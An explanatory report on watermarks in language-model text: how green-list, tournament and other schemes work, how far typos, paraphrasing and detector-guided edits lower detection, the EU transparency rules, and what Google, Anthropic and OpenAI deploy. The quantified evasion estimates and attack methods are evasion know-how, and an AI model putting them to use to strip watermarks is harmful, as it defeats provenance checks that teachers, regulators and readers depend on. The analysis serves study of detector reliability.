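Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a design that many later papers use for comparison. Each time the model is about to produce a token, the following happens:

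1. A program combines a secret key with the preceding token and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same key and preceding token always give the same split.
3. The model computes its usual probabilities. The program multiplies those of the green tokens by a fixed factor, then rescales them all so that they add up to 100%.
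4. The program picks the next token using the new probabilities.

Suppose a model has written "Dave will call you" and gives "soon" and "shortly" a probability of 50% each. If only "soon" is green, multiplying its odds by 7.4 raises its probability to 88%. Either word suits the sentence, so a reader won't notice the change. But after "Barack", the model may give "Obama" a probability of 99%. If "Obama" is red and every other token is green, its probability falls only to 93%.

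The watermark is therefore strong where the model has many reasonable choices and weak where it has few. Researchers measure this with entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probabilities more evenly. A story has higher entropy than a famous quotation or a list of dates.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the split at each position, counts the green tokens and computes:

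z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here G is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens scored, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the count expected by chance. A cut-off of 4 gives a false-positive rate of about 3 in 100,000, and a cut-off of 2.33 gives about 1%.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested texts of about 200 tokens with γ set to 0.5. The watermarked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with the 100 expected by chance, and 98.4% of them scored above 4. Most of the texts that scored lower had low entropy. One scored −1.13 because the model had reproduced a news article from memory, which left the watermark almost no word choices to influence.

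A person who doesn't know the key uses green tokens about as often as chance predicts, with or without typos. Adding typos to a human-written essay should therefore not change its risk of being falsely flagged, as it can with some of the detectors that judge style. Repetition is a bigger problem, because if "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an essay that uses the full name thirty times has the same coincidence counted thirty times. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair of tokens only once.

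### Choosing words by tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. It combines the key with the last four tokens, rather than only the last one, to determine several random scoring rules. Each rule gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1.

In a tournament with three rounds, the program draws eight candidates for the next token according to the model's usual probabilities, so a likely token may appear more than once. It pairs the candidates at random, and the one in each pair with the higher score under one rule advances. Ties are broken at random. It then compares the four winners in pairs under a second rule, and the remaining two under a third. The final winner becomes the next token. The main experiments used 30 rounds.

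To test a text, the detector recreates the rules at each position and averages the scores of the tokens that appear there. Text without the watermark should average about 0.5. In the first round, two different candidates are equally likely to score 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. The winner has a 1 in three of these four cases, so the average rises to 0.75. If both candidates are the same token, the choice has no effect and the average stays at 0.5, so this watermark also needs entropy.

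With two candidates in each match, the tournament leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible scoring rules, but the green list makes the model choose some words over others it would otherwise have used more often.

### How far one typo reaches

A typo can damage the watermark at several positions. If a model wrote "pressure" as one token and someone changes it to "presure", the word becomes two tokens, "pres" and "ure". The original token, which the program may have picked because it was green, is gone, and the new ones are green only by chance. The next token is unchanged, but the program chose it using the split for "pressure" and the detector now applies the split for "ure", so it is also green only by chance.

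In an invented example, a text has 200 tokens, of which 130 are green, and γ is 0.5. Its z-score is (130 − 100) / √50, or 4.24. Someone then misspells ten words, each of which turns from one token into three and disturbs the token after it. Of the 180 original tokens left undisturbed, 65%, or 117, are green. The 30 new pieces and the 10 disturbed tokens should include about 20 green ones. The text now has about 137 green tokens out of 220, compared with 110 expected by chance, and its z-score falls to 27 / √55, or 3.64.

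The ten typos raise the number of green tokens, but they raise the number expected by chance even more. The text's score is now below a cut-off of 4 but still well above one of 2.33. Whether the typos hide the watermark therefore depends on how many false accusations the detector's user will accept.

The text in this example was close to the cut-off from the start. The table compares it with a text that has 160 green tokens out of 200, about the average that Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured.

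| Misspelled words | z if 130 of 200 tokens were green | z if 160 of 200 tokens were green |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.24 | 8.49 |
| 10 | 3.64 | 7.28 |
| 20 | 3.10 | 6.20 |
| 40 | 2.15 | 4.30 |

A text of 200 tokens has roughly 150 words. A writer could misspell more than a quarter of the words in the second text without lowering its score below 4. Kirchenbauer and colleagues similarly argue that small surface changes should not seriously threaten a well-made watermark, because misspelling enough words to defeat it would ruin the text.

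Typos do more damage if the pattern depends on more of the preceding tokens. If the green list depended on the last four, each typo would disturb the next four tokens instead of one. Ten well-spaced typos would then lower the first text's score to 3.03 instead of 3.64. SynthID-Text also uses four tokens, so a typo should disturb the next four there too, although its scores are on a different scale. Designers accept this weakness because a pattern that depends on one token is easier to work out from a large sample of a chatbot's output. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using two or three tokens for the simple version of their method.

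### Random damage

Random edits usually leave enough of the pattern to separate watermarked from unmarked text. *ByteMark* (2026) reports a test that deleted each word with a probability of 15%. The AUROC stayed above 0.95 for four of the five methods tested, including the green-list watermark and SynthID-Text. The same was true of these four when the test inserted tokens instead. *VOW* (2026) describes a test that replaced 30% of eligible words, such as nouns and verbs, with synonyms, and most watermarks still reached an AUROC above 0.95, given enough text.

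Neither test used typos, but both changed far more words than a careless typist would. Deleting a word removes its token and changes the context of the next one, much as a typo does, but it doesn't leave word fragments as extra tokens.

Both papers warn that a high AUROC can hide missed detections. If edits lowered the z-score of every watermarked text from 8 to 3, the AUROC would still be above 0.99, but a cut-off of 4 would catch none of them.

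Some watermarks are much more fragile because they carry a message, such as a number that identifies the user's account. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tested several whose messages were 32 bits long, each bit a 0 or a 1. After edits to 10% of the words, the detectors almost never recovered a whole message. Even if each bit independently had a 90% chance of being right, all 32 would be right only about 3% of the time. After a few typos, a detector could still identify the text as a chatbot's but be unable to identify the user who requested it.

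Sensitivity to edits can also be useful. *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (2025) presents a watermark that shows whether someone has changed the text since the model wrote it. In one test, Gemini introduced misinformation by changing at most six words. The detector flagged 81% of single-token changes and 91% of two-token changes. A company could use such a watermark to show that nobody had altered its chatbot's advice, but a typo added to make the advice seem human might then make it look tampered with.

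### Edits chosen to lower the score

Edits chosen to defeat a particular detector can weaken a watermark far more than the same number of random typos. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated the difference for a text of 1,000 green tokens in which an editor changes 200. An editor who didn't know the green and red lists would create about 200 red tokens, leaving a z-score of 19. One who knew the lists and made the worst possible changes could create 400, lowering the score to 6.3.

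That text is long and has the strongest possible watermark. In *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking*, Li (2026) ran a harder test on shorter texts with weaker watermarks, from two recent models. Software with full access to the detector searched for the edits that most lowered the detector's score. Li also introduced a watermark that uses bytes instead of tokens. Computers store characters as bytes, and an English letter takes up one byte.

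In this design, the key and the preceding byte determine which bytes are green, and the model favours tokens made up mostly of green bytes. The detector ignores spaces and scores the text byte by byte, so it does not matter if a typo changes how a word is split into tokens. Replacing one letter with another changes only the scores of that letter and the next.

The table shows AUROC before and after the software edited the texts. The figures are averages over three keys, each tested on the same 128 prompts.

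| Model and watermark | Unedited | 5% of words edited | 30% of words edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, green list | 0.857 | 0.237 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3-8B, bytes | 0.754 | 0.530 | 0.080 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, green list | 0.894 | 0.336 | 0.000 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, bytes | 0.848 | 0.664 | 0.113 |

On Qwen, the green-list detector did worse than guessing after 5% of the words were edited. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would not help, because the detector would then tend to flag unmarked texts and miss unedited watermarked ones.

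The byte-based watermark did better, but its AUROC of 0.530 is close to guessing, and the method has problems even without edits. With a limit of 200 tokens, only 40 of 128 unedited texts from Qwen scored above 4 in the test with one key. In an earlier check on human writing, Li set the cut-off for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When Li left one source, such as film reviews or Wikipedia articles in a particular language, out of the texts used to set it, the detector wrongly flagged up to 8.8% of the texts from that source.

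The advantage over the green list may come from using small units rather than bytes specifically. Li also compared watermarks on different units under otherwise similar rules. After the edits, AUROCs on Qwen were 0.205 for tokens, 0.214 for whole words, 0.493 for characters and 0.467 for bytes. But the character and byte watermarks had also been harder to detect before the edits.

These results describe a worst case, not the effect of ordinary typos. The software could check how each change affected the score, while a student who types "presure" doesn't know which words carry the watermark. The study also set no limit on how much the edits could harm the writing. In the one-key test of the byte-based watermark, editing 5% of the words raised the perplexity of Qwen's texts by 83%, and no human readers judged the edited texts.

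### Rewriting by people, and the role of length

People can weaken a watermark considerably by rewriting a text, but detectors can often still find it if the text is long enough. For the follow-up study *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues asked 14 graduate students to rewrite watermarked answers to questions. The students knew about the watermark and tried to remove it while keeping the meaning and length. The most successful could win one of three $100 gift certificates.

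The students weakened the watermark more than two AI rewriting programs did, but the detector still found it after an average of about 800 tokens, or roughly 600 words, at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Rewriters tend to keep some names and phrases from the original, and each one preserves a little of the watermark's pattern. The students changed far more than someone who only adds typos, so typos alone should usually leave a text of that length detectable. Because 800 tokens is an average, the detector may still miss some of these texts.

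The z-score formula shows why length matters so much. If γ is 0.5 and a share g of the tokens is green, the length at which a text should reach a given z is:

T = (z / (2g − 1))²

With a cut-off of 4, a text with 80% green tokens must be about 44 tokens long to be detected. At 65% it needs 178 tokens, and at 55% it needs 1,600. Halving the excess over 50% quadruples the required length. Edits that only weaken a watermark may therefore be enough to keep a short text from being detected.

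Suppose a chatbot with this watermark wrote the letting agent's 16-token email about the boiler, and 80% of the tokens are green on average. The expected z-score is 2.4, just above the 1% cut-off. Changing "its" to "it's" turns one token into two and disturbs the next, which lowers the expected score to about 2.0. The added apostrophe could therefore hide the watermark, but the evidence was already weak, since the score would only just reach 4 even if all 16 tokens were green.

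Many people also paste part of a chatbot's answer into their own writing, and the unmarked text around it lowers the score for the whole document. Kirchenbauer and colleagues developed a detector that searches for the continuous stretch with the highest z-score. When they inserted 150 watermarked tokens into a human text, for a total of 600 tokens, the AUROC was above 0.95. Such a search needs a stricter cut-off, because the highest of many scores will sometimes be large by chance.

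When edits are scattered throughout a text, no long stretch remains intact. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (2024) treats such a text as a mix of tokens with and without the watermark. Adding up all the tokens' scores can hide the watermark, because the edited tokens dilute the total. The paper instead tests whether the scores as a whole have the distribution expected of unmarked text, so an unusual number of very high scores can reveal a watermark even if the average is ordinary. It proves that this test works better than adding up scores when edits are extensive and the watermark is weak. The proof applies to very long texts and to a watermark that uses a different random method from the green list to choose tokens.

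### Designs that tolerate insertions and deletions

Another approach is to stop the pattern from depending on neighbouring words. Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, use a long secret sequence of random numbers as the key. In their stronger version, each position in the sequence gives every token in the vocabulary a random number u between 0 and 1. If p is the token's probability, the program chooses the token with the smallest value of:

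−ln(u) / p

For example, "soon" might have a probability of 0.6 and a random number of 0.3, which gives a score of 2.0. If "shortly" has a probability of 0.4 and a random number of 0.8, its score is 0.56, and the model picks it because it has the lower score. Over all possible keys, the model picks each token exactly as often as it would without the watermark. But with any particular key, the chosen tokens tend to have high random numbers, and the detector tests for that.

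A typo that adds two tokens would shift the rest of the text out of alignment with the key. The detector therefore searches for the best alignment between the two, and can skip tokens in the text or positions in the key, with a small penalty for each skip. Once it skips the extra tokens, the following words match the key again.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method detected at least half of the 35-token news continuations written by two models, even after 40 to 50% of the tokens had been randomly changed. Typos would normally do much less damage. The method did far worse on a model that answered users' instructions, detecting only about a quarter of the unedited answers, which had a median length of around 100 tokens.

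Low entropy explains the difference. A model asked for the capital of France has fewer choices than one continuing a news story. Li rebuilt the method and tested it on Qwen's answers, where its AUROC was 0.474 even without edits. Tolerating typos is of little use if the watermark is too weak to detect in the original text. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to have lower entropy, so watermarks may become harder to detect.

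Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, prove that a watermark can survive insertions, deletions and substitutions affecting a fixed share of a text's tokens. Someone who misspells 5% of words makes more typos in a longer text, so a guarantee that covered only ten edits would not be enough for a book.

The method builds on error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message after some of it has been damaged. Each token stands for a position in a secret codeword, and these positions still make sense if someone deletes or inserts tokens. Typos can break a word into different tokens, and the proof covers this by treating any change in how the text splits into tokens as another edit.

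But the guarantee holds only if the text has enough entropy throughout, and the vocabulary must be larger the more security the designer wants. The proof also assumes that certain functions are hard to tell from random ones, a standard type of assumption in cryptography. It does not establish that a real chatbot's watermark would survive typos in 5% of words. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) argues that a very large vocabulary requires correspondingly high entropy, but natural language contains many tokens that are almost completely predictable.

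A watermark can also depend on the meaning of whole sentences. In the *PMARK* design (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes several candidates for the next sentence, and a program converts the meaning of each into a list of numbers. The program then measures how closely each list matches a secret pattern, and the key determines whether the sentence is chosen from the closer-matching half or the other half. A typo hardly changes a sentence's meaning, so it should rarely move the sentence into the other half.

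A watermark on sentences provides less evidence than one on tokens, because a text has far fewer sentences. Huo and colleagues compensate by testing each sentence against several secret patterns. They mainly tested the method on paraphrased text, where it did better than earlier watermarks on sentences or tokens.

### Whether any watermark can resist every edit

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that no watermark can resist unlimited editing if two assumptions hold. The paper calls a watermark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without making the text noticeably worse. A weak watermark only has to survive certain changes, such as a limited number of edits.

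One assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the original request. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of them can turn one good answer into almost any other. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) restates the second assumption more formally, requiring that the changes can lead from any good answer to any other without passing through a bad one, and that they do not repeat in a fixed cycle.

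To avoid false accusations, a detector must rarely flag unmarked text, so only a small share of all possible good answers can carry the watermark. Someone who keeps changing a text from one good answer to another will therefore probably reach one without the watermark if they continue long enough. They don't need the key, or even to know which watermark the model uses.

The final text has to be as good as the original but can differ in meaning. A student, for example, only needs another essay that would get the same grade. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on three watermarks. The average z-score of the green-list texts fell from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 rated the successfully altered texts only slightly worse than the originals.

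One could dispute either assumption. The quality of a specialized report may be hard to judge, and some requests have only a few good answers, with no path of small changes between them. But such requests also leave little room for a watermark, and none if there is only one good answer. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

The proof concerns a long series of changes that preserve a text's quality, so it does not imply that a few typos, which usually make a text worse, will remove a watermark. It is also consistent with the guarantee by Golowich and Moitra, which applies only when an editor changes a limited amount of the text.

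Golowich and Moitra point out that a determined attacker could avoid watermarks by using a model without one. They see robust watermarks as a defence mainly against "honest" editors, who only want to improve a text, and "lazy" ones, such as a student who asks a chatbot for an essay just before the deadline. Such a student may have time to add a few typos, but hardly enough to rewrite 600 words as thoroughly as the graduate students did.

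## Watermarks in public products

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark some of the text their models write. Google was doing so by 2024, and the other two started in 2026 to comply with European law. A student in France who asks a chatbot for an essay may therefore hand in a watermarked one.

### The European rule

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, this duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

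Independent experts wrote the code, a voluntary guide to complying with the law, and the Commission published it in June. Companies that sign it commit to marking methods that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible". The Commission's explanation sets no minimum detection rate and does not list the alterations, such as typos or paraphrasing, that a mark must survive. It also allows for differences between types of content and for the limits of current technology. A company could therefore argue that a watermark in a short message need not survive typos if no available method makes that possible.

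In a first draft of the code, the European Commission (2025) asked for advice on very short texts because marking them would reduce their quality. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, quotes the rules as requiring detectable text "with the exception of very short text". The letting agent's 13-word email about the boiler would presumably be exempt.

Article 50(4) separately requires visible labels on some AI text published to inform the public about matters of public interest. This does not cover an email to one tenant about a boiler, so the tenant should not expect a label either.

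### What each company marks

Google's watermark for text is SynthID-Text, the tournament method described earlier. Information Age reports that Google applies SynthID to most of the text it generates with AI. Google has released SynthID-Text as open source, so other developers can add it to their own models. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) announced the company's decision but did not specify which products' text carries the watermark, in which countries, or who may test text for it. She warned that overlapping AI labels and legal notices could confuse the people they are supposed to help.

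Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text with its own key. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark applies worldwide because the company does not yet have a lasting way to limit it by region. The company's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists supported models from the newest, Claude Fable 5.2, back to Opus 3, across Claude's own apps, the service for developers, and access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The main exception is that text from six older models may lack a reliable watermark if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

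Anthropic's detector is in a private preview. Regulators, police, news organizations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organizations and EU civil society groups can request access, as can some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. Members of the general public cannot.

OpenAI announced its watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations". Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the rollout covers eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for users in the EU. Developers anywhere can switch the watermark on for certain models, but it is off by default. OpenAI lets only approved researchers and expert organizations use the detector, because it may miss watermarks or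 find them where there are none.

Whether a text is watermarked therefore depends partly on where the writer lives. If the letting agent works in Britain, an email from a current Claude model is watermarked, while one from ChatGPT normally is not. The restrictions on detectors also make evasion harder, because an agent who adds typos cannot check whether the typos have removed the watermark.

### What OpenAI's tests imply about typos

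OpenAI tested its detector with a cut-off intended to give a 1% false-positive rate. Rijo reports that the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology, and in about 95% of 400-token passages (roughly 300 words). The detection rate was substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has less choice of wording.

The 17% in Rijo's headline is the detection rate after OpenAI changed a quarter of the words. The headline omits the length of the passages and how OpenAI chose and changed the words, so it doesn't show that edits always cut detection from 80% to 17%. A quarter of the words is also far more than most people would misspell. In a 150-word passage, it would be about 38 words, while someone trying to seem human might add two or three typos.

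A rough calculation suggests what those few typos would do. Suppose detection scores follow a bell curve. With a cut-off of 2.33 standard deviations above chance, a detection rate of 80% implies that watermarked passages average about 3.17. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that textGrain, like SynthID-Text, uses the four preceding tokens, so each typo can spoil five. If each misspelled word also turns from one token into three, three typos leave 185 of the original 200 tokens intact in a text of 206, and the average score becomes:

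3.17 × 185 / √(200 × 206) = 2.89

About 71% of passages would still score above the cut-off. The table gives the same estimate for other numbers of well-spaced typos.

| Misspelled words | Detected at 200 tokens | Detected at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 71% | 93% |
| 10 | 48% | 86% |
| 20 | 19% | 70% |

Only the first row comes from OpenAI's tests. The estimates in the other rows may understate detection, since the same method predicts that changing a quarter of the words at random would cut detection of 200-token passages to about 6%, below the 17% OpenAI reported. But OpenAI may have used longer passages in that test, which would explain the difference. Either way, a few typos should have little effect on detection of a page of text, while ten in a short passage could reduce it considerably.

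Anthropic publishes no detection rates in its two articles. It says only that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, and that replacing every word will.

Part of textGrain's weakness after editing comes from its design. OpenAI limits how strongly the key can influence each word, which preserves some of the variety in the model's replies. Some older watermarks, such as the Gumbel-max method that Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, let the key settle each choice completely. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) compare the two mathematically. They consider a text of n tokens in which only a share n^−p still carries the watermark after editing. The model's uncertainty, meaning the probability that it does not pick its favourite token, is n^−q. For very long texts, reliable detection is possible only if:

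- p + q < 1/2 for the basic version of textGrain
- 2p + q < 1 for Gumbel-max

If the model has plenty of choice throughout, q is 0 and the two limits are the same, but they differ when the text is predictable. For 10,000 tokens and a q of 0.4, the model gives its most likely token a probability of about 97.5%. The limits then correspond to about 40% of tokens still carrying the watermark for textGrain, but only 6% for Gumbel-max. These percentages are illustrative, because the theory describes how the limits change with length, not their exact values for a particular text. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also propose a more sensitive detector for textGrain, so later detectors may work better on edited text.

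### Whether 1% means 1%

The false-positive rate depends on the secret key and on the kind of text. The theory behind most watermarks guarantees a rate only on average over all possible keys, but a company normally uses one key for everything. Suppose nine keys in ten never flag human text and the tenth flags 10% of it. The average is 1%, but a company using the tenth key would flag 10% of the human text it tests.

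Dao and colleagues tested 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks, usually on 10,000 unwatermarked texts of each kind. They had to rebuild textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report. The rebuilt detector's false-positive rate averaged 1%, but on the worst kind of text the rate exceeded 1.5% for 4.5% of keys, and some keys flagged more than twice the intended share of texts.

SynthID-Text did much worse on unfamiliar material. The researchers tested the version of its detector that they think Google uses, which sets its cut-off using samples of unwatermarked text. With a cut-off set on ordinary web pages, the detector worked as intended on similar pages. On computer code, however, every key wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of unwatermarked files, and the average key flagged over a third. Nearly every key failed on about half of the collections tested, not only on code. Google's and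 Anthropic's detectors are not public and may use different cut-offs, so these figures do not show how often either company wrongly flags human text.

Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter cut-off for watermarks with a theoretical guarantee, which include textGrain but not this version of SynthID-Text. To keep the overall risk to 1%, they would flag a text only if the theoretical chance of a false positive is at most 0.0025%. At that cut-off, their version of textGrain still caught 99.9% of 1,000-token passages, but more short texts would be missed. The bell-curve calculation suggests that OpenAI's detector would catch only about 19% of 200-token passages with this cut-off, even without typos.

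### What a positive or negative result means

A detected watermark is evidence that a particular company's model produced some of the text. It does not show how much of the text the model produced or whose ideas the text contains. Anthropic says that its detector cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, and that the watermark carries no information about the user. Someone may also have changed the text after the model produced it.

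A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Each company's detector looks only for that company's watermark, so OpenAI's detector would normally find nothing in text from Claude. The text may also come from a model without a watermark, be too short, or have lost its watermark through editing.

Suppose a university tests 1,000 passages of 200 tokens with OpenAI's detector. People wrote 500, ChatGPT wrote 250 with a watermark, and other models wrote 250. At a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector correctly flags 200 passages and wrongly flags about 8. A flagged passage therefore has a 96% chance of coming from ChatGPT. Of the roughly 792 passages it does not flag, 495 are human, so the absence of a flag raises the chance of a human author only from 50% to about 62%.

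### A short email and a polished draft

If a chatbot wrote the agent's 16-token email about the boiler, a detector would probably miss it with or without the misplaced apostrophe. If textGrain's signal were as strong per token as in the psychology passages, a detector set to flag 1% of unwatermarked emails would catch about 8% of such emails with "its" and 4% with "it's". Tools such as Sinceerly that both shorten emails and add typos would weaken the evidence further.

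The estimated detection rate for a 300-word letter about the tenant's deposit is still 93% with three typos added. The typos might convince the tenant that the agent wrote the letter, but someone with access to the right detector could find that a chatbot probably produced much of it.

Axios warned in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that communications staff who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own press releases could add an AI watermark to them. The risk seems small for light proofreading. Anthropic explains that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a handful of corrections may be too few to detect. A translation is watermarked throughout because Claude chooses every word.

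If Claude's watermark is about as strong as OpenAI's, OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of the difference. In a 400-token letter, the detection rate would be about 2% if Claude chose 5% of the tokens, 37% if it chose half, and 95% if it chose all of them. The detector would therefore probably flag a letter that an agent wrote in Polish and had Claude translate, even though the content was entirely the agent's own. It probably would not flag a letter that the agent wrote in imperfect English if Claude fixed only the grammar.

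Style-based detectors may be more likely to flag the second agent's letter. As described earlier, Pangram flagged 64% of older human abstracts after Gemini polished them. A letter can therefore pass a watermark test and still look machine-written to a classifier, and the tenant couldn't learn from either result whether the agent had checked its claims about the deposit.
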